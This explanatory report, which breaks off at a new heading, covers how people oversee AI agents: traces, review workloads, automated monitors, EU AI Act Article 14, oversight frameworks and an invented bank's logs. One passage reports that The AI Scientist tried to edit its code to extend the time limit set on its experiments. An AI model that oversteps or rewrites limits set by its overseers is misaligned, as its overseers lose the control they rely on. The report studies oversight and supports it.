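# Oversight tools for the everyday work that AI systems do on their own

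## What has to be understood, and why people cannot read it all

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out many steps towards a goal set by a person or another program. A language model on its own can draft a letter for a person to decide whether to send, but an agent with access to an email account can send the letter itself. Companies now use agents to write software, process applications, query databases and move files. Most of this work is low-level, meaning that each step is small (editing one file, querying one database, rejecting one form) and no person specifically asked for it.

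Overseeing the work that AI systems do on their own means finding out what a system did, judging it, and being able to correct it or answer for it. This matters to the developers who build the models, the deployers (organisations that put agents to work), the regulators who supervise deployers, and the members of the public who live with the results. All of them face the same obstacle, which is that agents take steps faster than people can read about them. Proposed remedies include human review of selected decisions, records that outsiders can use, AI systems that read those records, checks on results, and limits on what people delegate to agents.

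### From a goal to a trace

An agent works in a loop. The deployer's software gives the model a text containing standing instructions, the goal, and a list of tools with a description of the inputs each one needs. The model continues the text, often starting with a plan and some reasoning (the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it answers or acts). It then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it in a fixed format that ordinary software can parse. The deployer's software runs the function, adds the result to the text, and returns the longer text to the model, which writes the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the software stops it. Because each result can change what the model does next, nobody can list the steps in advance.

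*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts agents' tools into perception tools, which fetch and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment. An agent's tools determine what it can do, but how much it does without asking anyone depends on how the deployer has configured it.

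An invented bank uses AI agents to handle 10,000 client applications a day. An agent must check each application against the bank's rules, then accept it, reject it or refer it to a member of staff. One applicant has recently married, and her passport and payslip show different surnames. The agent opens her form, extracts the text of both documents, queries an address register, compares her income with a threshold, notes the name mismatch, writes "rejected" into her client file and sends her a letter. Including the small operations in between, the log of her application has about 40 steps.

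A trace is the stored record of such a run. It contains the instructions, the model's outputs, and the tool calls and their results, with timestamps. A single entry might show that at 10:42:07 the agent sent a surname and a postcode to the address register and got no match. Traces exist only where the deployer's software keeps them, usually so that engineers can find out why a program broke. If one agent passes part of the job to another, there are two traces, and someone has to join them before either makes sense.

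### What was done, why, and whether it was right

The bank may want to know three things about the rejection, and the trace is a much better source for some than for others.

What the agent did is the easy part to understand. If the log is complete, an engineer needs only the tool calls and their results to see which records the agent opened and what it wrote into the file.

Establishing why it did so is harder. The trace holds the instructions and the chain of thought, which may mention the two surnames. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the model, and people disagree about whether it faithfully reflects what produced the rejection. A manager who wants to prevent a hundred more such letters needs to know the real cause, which could as easily be a badly worded instruction as a quirk of the model.

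To find out whether the rejection was authorised and right, the bank has to look outside the trace. Authorisation depends on the bank's rules, which might let its agents reject an application for low income but require them to refer any doubt about identity to staff. An action can be within the rules and still be wrong. The applicant is one person with two surnames, and a marriage certificate would prove it, but nobody asked her for one, so it isn't in the log. She and the regulator care mostly about whether the rejection was right, which an engineer's log isn't designed to show.

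### Oversight and control

Laws and standards call for "human oversight" of AI systems, with little agreement on what it involves. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "oversight" and "control", found the usage muddled, and proposed a distinction. They define control as operational work, done before or during a task, that aims to prevent failures. Oversight, in their terms, either happens afterwards or is part of policy and governance, and it involves detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to prevent future ones.

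At the bank, control includes a permission setting that stops the agent from rejecting anyone on identity grounds, and a clerk who has to approve each letter before it is sent. A monthly review of old rejections, an appeal route for the applicant and the bank's liability for the harm it does her are all forms of oversight. Some cases are harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose, before release, to find its faults) as oversight, although it comes beforehand. They also point out that a quality inspector on a production line is either part of the system or an outside check on it, depending on where management draws the system's boundary. They want organisations to record that choice.

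The division is useful mainly because control and oversight after the event fail in different ways. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. In an open-ended job, the limits are incomplete and the person often cannot keep up. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human who merely confirms what a machine has already computed supplies "a veneer of human oversight". Oversight after the event avoids the time pressure, but an audit of logs only helps if the auditor can recognise from them that something went wrong. Detecting a problem also does not stop it from recurring, so a bank that discovers the surname problem in March still needs some form of control to stop it in April.

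### How much there is to read

The simplest way to oversee the work would be to have people read the traces. The invented bank handles 10,000 applications a day, each with 40 steps, which makes 400,000 steps. If a reader needs 15 seconds for each step, reading them all would take about 1,667 hours every day. With eight-hour shifts and no breaks, the bank would need about 208 full-time readers.

Fifteen seconds a step is also an optimistic estimate. One step may return a six-page account statement, and at a minute a step the bank would need 833 readers. Even at fifteen seconds a step, each application takes ten minutes to review, which may not be much less than a clerk would have spent handling it by hand. Economists who study the cost of verification start from this kind of comparison. The estimate also assumes that the 208 readers stay alert all day, which experiments on automation bias,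 the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, give reason to doubt. After all this reading, the bank would know what its agents did, but only partly why they did it and whether it was right.

Software companies are a convenient example of how organisations handle this problem, because they log both the work and its review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a set of proposed edits, called a pull request, and by custom a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program.

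*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI. The company paid for coding tools and did not cap their use.

Comparing developers who used AI with developers who did not would have misled, since early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly output after starting with AI with the same developer's output before, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months to subtract whatever was happening to everyone. Because people started at different times, economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.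 The baseline model is

log(y_it) = α_i + β₁·Adopted_it + β₂·Post_t + ε_it

where y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, α_i absorbs everything stable about that developer, Adopted equals one in months when the usage logs show the developer using an AI tool, Post equals one after the target was announced, and ε_it is the leftover error. The coefficient β₁ then measures the average change that came with adoption. Reading it as a causal effect requires the assumption that adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues. Flat trends before adoption support the assumption without proving it.

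Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI's share of that increase is less certain. The preferred estimate, which compares developers only within the same calendar month, gives a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of AI use. Two stricter estimators give smaller average effects, and one of those effects is not statistically significant. For oversight, the number of pull requests matters more than its cause, because someone has to review them either way.

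The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. If 89% is a fair figure for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because both their share and the total number of pull requests roughly tripled.

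The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved silently held at around half. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Commented reviews therefore grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and silent approvals and machines accounted for the rest of the growth. The number of comments is only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting.

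In the measures they had, He and colleagues found no sign that anything broke. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged. They treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Review became lighter overall, but reviewers did not give AI work less scrutiny than other work. For the same author, month and size of change, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The data come from one enthusiastic company with unlimited budgets, and He and colleagues regard the numbers as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see.

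Evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is similar but harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code from 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed near 80% throughout for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically lower for those with a trace of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and fell below 30% for "fleet operators" (apparently contributors who run many agents). But the gap between AI and non-AI work disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, and only about half of the fleet operators' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Some of the difference therefore comes from who uses agents heavily and how those people already worked. *On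 Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people made together with AI in the open-source projects it covers closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

One way to help reviewers keep up is to give them AI, and many already use it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of survey respondents used AI to understand changes or guide their review. The data did not support the idea that this solves the volume problem. The interviews suggest that developers may instead be turning to AI because they have more to review.

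### The figures from inside an AI company

The largest published numbers are self-reported by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says this figure is conservative because its attribution method has gaps. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the extra code either way. The company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. It estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on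 its claude.ai service.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published counts of its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the same order of magnitude, but both articles repeat one company post and so count as one source. Automated monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which looks at activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

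At the invented bank's rate of 15 seconds per decision, reading a billion decisions would take more than four million hours, or about 17,000 people reading eight hours a day, every day for a month. Anthropic evidently did not try to read everything. People there see 50 transcripts, one in every 2,000 of those a machine has already flagged as suspicious. Only the company can check whether those 50 are the right ones to read.

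METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding does not by itself confirm the share of code or the number of agents. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

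### Agents that act, and fields that have hardly started

Volume would matter less if agents mostly looked things up. Somebody can still catch the mistake when an agent misreads an address register, but once the agent has sent the rejection letter, it has already affected the applicant. Stein's study is the main evidence on whether agents are equipped to look things up or to act. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. A language model sorted the tools by type, and human experts who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time. The share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months.

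People quote that figure as a share of agent tool use, but Stein counted downloads of the software packages that contain the tools, and could match only 3,854 of 19,388 packages to download data. A download records an installation, not how often an agent called the tool, and the method credits every tool in a package with one use. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Only 36% of the tools that developers published, as opposed to downloaded, were action tools. The study is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to change things, but weak evidence of how many changes agents make.

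General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or run arbitrary code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can take actions. This matters for oversight because general-purpose tools can leave records that are hard to interpret. A tool built to transfer money has an obvious risk and leaves an entry that a reader can understand, but if an agent makes the same transfer through a browser, the reader has to work out from a string of clicks that money moved.

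All this arguably describes one industry. Software accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's data and 90% of the downloads. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which software engineering made up nearly half of all agent tool calls through the company's public interface for developers, while other industries had barely begun using agents. In the US Census Bureau's survey, only about 22% of American firms reported using AI in July 2026. That figure covers AI of any kind, so the share running agents must be smaller. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% typically let their agents take no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. An agent with that limit would complete at most a quarter of the bank's 40 steps unattended.

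For most employers, the gap between what agents do and what people can follow is probably still small, and an office that runs a few dozen short tasks a day can read them all. The invented bank is ahead of common practice but plausible. Finance stands out in Stein's data as a high-stakes field with more action tools than the general pattern would predict, and the number of published packages able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Software may also turn out to be easier to oversee than other work, because programmers can run tests and undo a bad change, while a rejected applicant cannot undo the decision.

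*Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), the agenda that Anthropic's in-house research institute published on 7 May 2026, treats the choice of oversight tools as unsettled. It asks whether transparency rules and tools could let a broad set of people, beyond the leading AI companies, easily study real-world use of AI. It also asks whether agents can have a unique identity that they reliably give even when no person directly controls them, so that existing law has something to apply to. For research that AI systems carry out themselves, the agenda asks how people could keep meaningful visibility and control. Finally, it asks, "How effectively can we use AI to govern AI systems?", and where people are still better at oversight or must stay in the loop regardless because of law or social norms.

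## The case for having people review the decisions that matter

Supporters of human review usually want a person to examine the decisions that can seriously harm someone, rather than all 400,000 of the bank's daily steps. The reviewer would see those decisions before or soon after they take effect and have the power to change them. Part of the argument is that reviewers would catch errors, but some of it would hold even if agents made fewer errors than clerks do, because a person can answer for a decision, consider facts that nobody gave the system, and listen to whoever the decision affects.

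Having a person who can be held accountable matters most when no outcome is plainly correct. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. A family that gets nothing cannot point to a mistake, but it can reasonably expect some official to have adopted those priorities, to defend them, and to face consequences if they prove indefensible. An agent can write a justification on request, but nobody can discipline or sue it.

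An agent may also lack facts that a decision depends on. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, points out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also works out how to pursue the goal. The agent bases this on its instructions and the documents it can open. A capable model may well have learned that people change their names when they marry. But if the bank's applicant rang her branch last week to explain and nobody entered the call in her file, the agent can't take it into account. Its instructions also may not allow a three-day wait for a marriage certificate. A clerk can ask the branch and decide that three days is a reasonable wait.

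The simplest way to learn about the marriage is to ask her. EU law partly provides for this. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people seek human intervention in many decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to explain to affected people what part the system played in such decisions. Banks that use these systems to judge creditworthiness must plan how they will handle complaints.

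Human review has support from legislators, researchers and AI companies. The EU wrote it into the AI Act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who work in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, call it a critical and perhaps final safeguard in their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", since the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh criticize the usual approach, in which a company puts a person next to the system and assumes that person will supervise it, and they quote OpenAI's assurance as an example.

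### What Article 14 requires

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, and AI that its provider intends for one of eight listed areas, such as employment, education or access to essential services. The provider is the company that supplies the finished system, which is often built on another developer's model. Judging a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so the invented bank's agents are high-risk if its applicants want credit. It is less clear whether the agents are high-risk if applicants only want a current account.

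Rules based on intended use are hard to apply to an agent that can do almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission proposes to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not help a provider whose other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A bank that gives a general-purpose agent a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

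Article 14 is the Act's provision on human oversight. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of their own automation bias;
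- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They are meant to reduce the risk that remains after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that these requirements cover matters such as risk management, data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

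Article 14 requires people to approve individual decisions in only one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. For all other decisions, including those about credit, legislators left providers and deployers to work out when a person must review them.

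The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. For stand-alone systems in the listed areas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems.

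The same regulation weakened a duty that directly affects reviewers. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that literacy. The legislators argued that the stricter rule burdened small firms in particular.

### Agents that act faster than people

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents at all. The oversight it describes requires an overseer who can understand the system's behaviour in time to respond, and can then halt or reverse it. The bank's agents may finish an application before a clerk has opened the file. If one agent passes work to others, the clerk must follow several runs at once.

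An automatic stop button has a similar weakness. Engineers must specify in advance which events trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that matches none of them. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to go back to. The bank can change "rejected" back to "open" in its own records, but it cannot unsend the letter.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the people who design oversight and the people who carry it out. Deployers must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use when certain risks arise. They read the Act as not requiring deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. That may be too strong, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which could include those measures. Elsewhere Gardhouse and colleagues say more cautiously that the duty to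 follow instructions "does not clearly extend" to complex oversight mechanisms. Providers, in turn, need detailed information about the underlying model to help people interpret an agent's behaviour, but the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough of it.

Their objections are strongest against continuous supervision, which would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. They are weaker against review at a few chosen points, because the agent's speed doesn't matter at a step where the software makes it wait, such as before sending a letter. Article 14 seems to allow this kind of review, because its measures need only be proportionate to the risk. The reviewer still has to understand, within a few minutes, why the agent proposed the letter.

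### From goal to plan to action

Passi and Singh try to work out what a person would need to do that job properly. They start from what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. A person gives the agent a goal, the model turns the goal into a plan, and connected software carries out the plan, and each step can go wrong. The bank's goal might be to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be. Comparing the names on two documents seems a reasonable plan, and so does failing an application when the names differ. But the bank then rejects a woman whose identity was never really in doubt.

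One of Passi and Singh's examples is The AI Scientist, a research automation system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments, as it should have. Anyone who saw only the finished result would have missed this. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but still fail sometimes, and they think a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people stop checking its work.

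They name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge means that a clerk at the bank understands the agent's limits, including that it treats any difference in surname as a failed identity check. Observation means that she can see this happened in the case in front of her. Control means that she or the bank can restrict what the agent does, for instance by forbidding it to reject anyone on identity grounds. Intervention means pausing, correcting or reversing its work before the damage spreads.

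Passi and Singh's main criticism is that builders of the products they observed emphasised intervention and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. They say this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. A bank clerk who sees only "Reject this applicant?" and two buttons has the formal power to intervene but no basis for using it. If the rejection turns out to be wrongful, the bank can blame her anyway. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little chance of preventing.

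Passi and Singh then divide oversight by when it happens. Steering happens before a run, when people set permissions and budgets, explain the task and correct the plan. Monitoring happens during the run. Auditing happens afterwards, when someone reconstructs what the agent did and decides whether it was acceptable. Loose steering leaves the agent to guess, but spelling out every detail can take as much work as doing the job. Monitoring requires quick judgments about work that is still changing, and auditing may come too late. Passi and Singh drew these lessons largely from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so applying them to banks is an argument by analogy.

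Builders have to make it possible to inspect agents' work, and deployers have to give reviewers time, training, relevant expertise and the authority to halt a run, instead of expecting users to try harder.

### Who oversees what

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It covers AI systems in general and is organised mainly by who does the overseeing and what they can change. The *task layer* includes the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The *oversight layer* consists of the people, technology and rules used to oversee the task layer. Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three parts.

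In real-time oversight, someone can stop or override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look at many cases together and change the system, the staffing or the task. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. All three kinds of overseer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and each can pass a problem to the others.

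At the bank, a clerk could correct the married applicant's rejection within the day. But the clerk sees one case at a time and might take the error for a one-off. An analyst who compares rejections across several weeks could find that many of the rejected applicants had recently married. A compliance officer could then require the bank to stop using the agent for identity checks until someone fixes it. Passi and Singh also want teams and institutions involved, but Gaube and colleagues are more specific about what each should do.

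The two frameworks agree on much of what a reviewer needs. Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. These conditions are close to what Passi and Singh mean by knowledge and observation. For intervention to work, overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action must exist. Both groups use "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood, who would count steering and approval points as control.

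Gaube and colleagues add that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer can fall short by letting errors through or by overturning good decisions, so the researchers describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as one where people and AI together do better than either would alone. Appointing a reviewer is therefore not enough to show that oversight is effective, and experiments are needed to measure how well reviewers perform.

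They provide a template for applying all this. An organisation describes the task, the system and its known failures, and the people involved. Then, for each kind of oversight, it records who does it, what tools and authority they have, which signals they watch and how often, what rule they use to decide, and what they can do about a problem. The seminar's participants filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

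In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and poor audio or an unfamiliar accent can lower an applicant's score by causing errors in the transcript. A tool warns the hiring manager when the transcript is unreliable, so that the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. Technicians watch for shifts in the scores of different groups. Filling in the template showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

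That is useful to learn from a form, but the evidence is modest. The template's developers tested it themselves, and they report that it helped them think, not that it reduced harm. The hiring system also produces one score per applicant, which is much easier to oversee than a run of 40 actions. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits before they are deployed.

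### The tools a reviewer would use

Four kinds of tool follow from this view, and some are already common in agent software.

Before an agent starts, a *plan preview* shows what it intends to do, so that a person can correct a misunderstanding when doing so takes almost no effort. Some products keep a live version of the plan on screen during the run. Agents revise their plans as they go, so approving the plan doesn't mean approving everything that follows.

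An *approval point* makes the agent wait for a person before it takes a particular action. Approval points are most justified when the action is hard to reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside the organisation. Passi and Singh describe such pauses as deliberate friction, and consider where to put them the central design problem. An agent that asks too often saves nobody any work, but approval becomes a formality if the agent asks too rarely or gives the reviewer no information to judge by.

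A *linked view* connects each part of a result to the steps that produced it. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the relevant actions and reasoning. They illustrate the need with Magentic-One, a system in which five agents work together. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A reviewer reading about 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check the answer.

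Different reviewers need different views. Passi and Singh suggest giving detailed traces to an expert with a high-stakes task, and automatic alerts and simple summaries to a novice. Both reviewers need the source documents to confirm any reasoning they are shown.

*Undo* restores things to how they were before the agent acted. It works well for files and database entries if the software saved the earlier version. It doesn't work for a letter that has been delivered, but the bank could hold letters until the evening, which would leave a few hours to cancel them. When undo is dependable, fewer steps need approval in advance.

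### Which of the bank's 40 steps would stop

Suppose that the bank puts these tools into its application process. Its 40 steps might divide as follows.

| Part of the run | Steps | Does the agent wait for a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the form; extract text from the passport and payslip | 14 | No | Reading changes nothing, and the agent can repeat it |
| Query the address register; compare income with the threshold | 15 | No | These are lookups and arithmetic, which a reviewer can check later |
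| Compare the names and record any mismatch | 3 | Yes, if there is a mismatch | The bank's rules reserve doubts about identity for staff |
| Draft the decision and enter it in the client file | 5 | No, but the entry stays marked "proposed" | The bank can undo it, provided no other program acts on it first |
| Prepare and send the letter | 3 | Yes, if it is a rejection | The bank cannot take it back, and it harms the applicant if it is wrong |

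The recently married applicant's case would stop at step 32, before the agent had drafted any decision. That is better than stopping only at the letter, where a clerk would see a finished rejection and be tempted to confirm it. At step 32 she would see an open question, with images of the passport and payslip side by side and the two surnames highlighted. She could write to the applicant for the marriage certificate and let the run continue once she received it.

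An applicant with matching names and a low income would reach the letter stage. The clerk would then see the proposed reason, the income figure the agent used, and the payslip line it came from. If the agent had mistaken a weekly wage for a monthly one, she could notice the error from the payslip line, but not from the income figure and the threshold alone.

If the agents refer 500 of the day's 10,000 applications for doubts about identity and propose to reject another 1,000, the bank has 1,500 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or about 31 full-time reviewers, compared with 208 reviewers to read every step. Some banks can afford this, but it leaves 8,500 acceptances that nobody has looked at, and a wrongful acceptance can also do harm, for instance when a fraudster borrows in someone else's name. The bank could have staff audit 1% of the acceptances afterwards. That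 would take about two more people and would reveal common faults, but a fault that affects one acceptance in a thousand would appear in the sample only about once every 12 days.

The number of stops can fall over time. Once an analyst notices that most name mismatches come from recent marriages, the bank can instruct its agents to ask for a marriage certificate whenever two surnames differ, and to refer the case to a clerk only if the certificate doesn't explain the difference.

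## The case for records that outsiders can use

The clerk who takes up the married applicant's case at step 32 can settle it because the software shows the passport and the payslip side by side. If nothing had recorded what the agent read, she would have only its verdict. An AI auditor, or a regulator who took up the complaint a year later, would have the same problem. People who put records first therefore don't have to decide who should read them. They argue that nobody can oversee work unless it leaves a record that can be traced to a particular agent and to the organisation responsible for it.

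An AI agent's work should be easier to trace than a clerk's, because software can log everything the agent opens, while a clerk doesn't note down every document she glances at. The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes this point in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) but adds that visibility into agents remains limited. Engineers' logs suit the people who built the system, but outsiders, such as regulators or companies that deal with the agent, need to find the same facts without the builders' help.

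### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues made an early and detailed case for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They define visibility as information about who uses agents, where, why and how. They want this information for agents in actual use, because tests before release miss the effects of tools or instructions that a deployer adds later. They examine three ways to get it.

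An *agent identifier* marks an output as coming from an agent. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. Its designer must choose which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to a specific agent or only reveals that some agent was involved. The identifier can also lead to an *agent card*, which describes the underlying model and its test results, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind the agent. If several people report that an agent is running a financial scam, a regulator could take the identifier from the transactions, look up the card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

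*Real-time monitoring* means software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them. It needs no stored records, which appeals to companies that don't want their confidential data on someone else's servers. But it can catch only problems that are recognisable at that moment, such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool. Other problems are visible only when many agents are compared. If agents from competing shops raised their prices in step, none of them would look suspicious alone, and the monitor would need identifiers to tell which agents had dealt with one another.

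*Activity logs* record what an agent did so that people can investigate later. The deployer can log how a tool fitted into the whole run, and the company that provides the tool can log what happened on its own systems. Harm can take a long time to appear, for instance when a hiring agent turns out to have been biased for years, so Chan and colleagues think some logs must outlast the agents that produced them.

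They offer all this as options whose feasibility needs more research, and they don't call for imposing it at once. One of their main worries is privacy. As agents take over people's errands, a record of what an agent did becomes a record of what its user did, and governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. They would therefore collect more detail only where the activity is riskier.

### A trace for one application

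The invented bank's trace of the married applicant's case, from before the bank introduced approval points, might open with a header that holds whatever stays the same throughout the run.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run | R-58213, 40 steps, 10:41:40 to 10:42:31 | Which application, and when? |
| Lead agent | A-0417 | Who acted? |
| Responsible party | The bank's client onboarding department | Who answers for it? |
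| Authority | Onboarding rules, version 12, which the head of department approved: the agent may reject for low income and must refer doubts about identity to staff | On whose authority? |
| Permissions | Read forms, query the address register, enter decisions, send letters | What could it do? |
| Model | For A-0417, the developer's model, version 4.2, with the bank's instruction text, version 31 | With which model? |

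Six of the 40 entries follow. The bank pays another company to read documents, so the first two come from that company's agent, D-88.

| Step | Time | Who acted | Tool and data | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10:41:48 | D-88, for A-0417 | Text extraction, passport scan | Surname "Marsh" | Nothing |
| 9 | 10:41:55 | D-88, for A-0417 | Text extraction, payslip scan | Surname "Hale" | Nothing |
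| 17 | 10:42:07 | A-0417 | Address register, surname "Hale" and postcode | No match | Nothing |
| 31 | 10:42:19 | A-0417 | Name comparison, results of steps 4 and 9 | Mismatch | A note in the client file |
| 36 | 10:42:24 | A-0417 | Decision entry, reason "identity mismatch" | Accepted | Status went from "open" to "rejected" |
| 40 | 10:42:31 | A-0417 | Letter service, rejection template | Sent | The applicant gets a letter |

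This settles one part of her complaint in about a minute. Step 36 lists the mismatch as the reason for the rejection, and under the rule in the header, only staff may decide cases where identity is in doubt, so the agent had no authority to decide this one. The permissions line shows that nothing stopped the agent because the bank had allowed it to enter any decision. An ombudsman could work this out without relying on the model's chain of thought, whose faithfulness people dispute, and would know to ask who had set the permissions.

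The version numbers help the bank find other people who were wrongly rejected. If it suspects that version 31 of its instructions was badly worded, it can search for every run that used version 31, recorded a name mismatch and ended in a rejection. That would turn up other recently married applicants before they complained.

How detailed the entries should be is a matter of judgment. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a very similar bank and conclude that it could not practically keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They advise companies to log at a useful level of detail, and to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than agents that summarise meetings. They also note that network security engineers who faced too much traffic learned to record a sample, perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling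 works for spotting general trends, but it would leave nearly all rejected applicants without a record. For decisions about individuals, the bank would do better to shorten each entry than to skip whole runs.

### Linking agents across organisations

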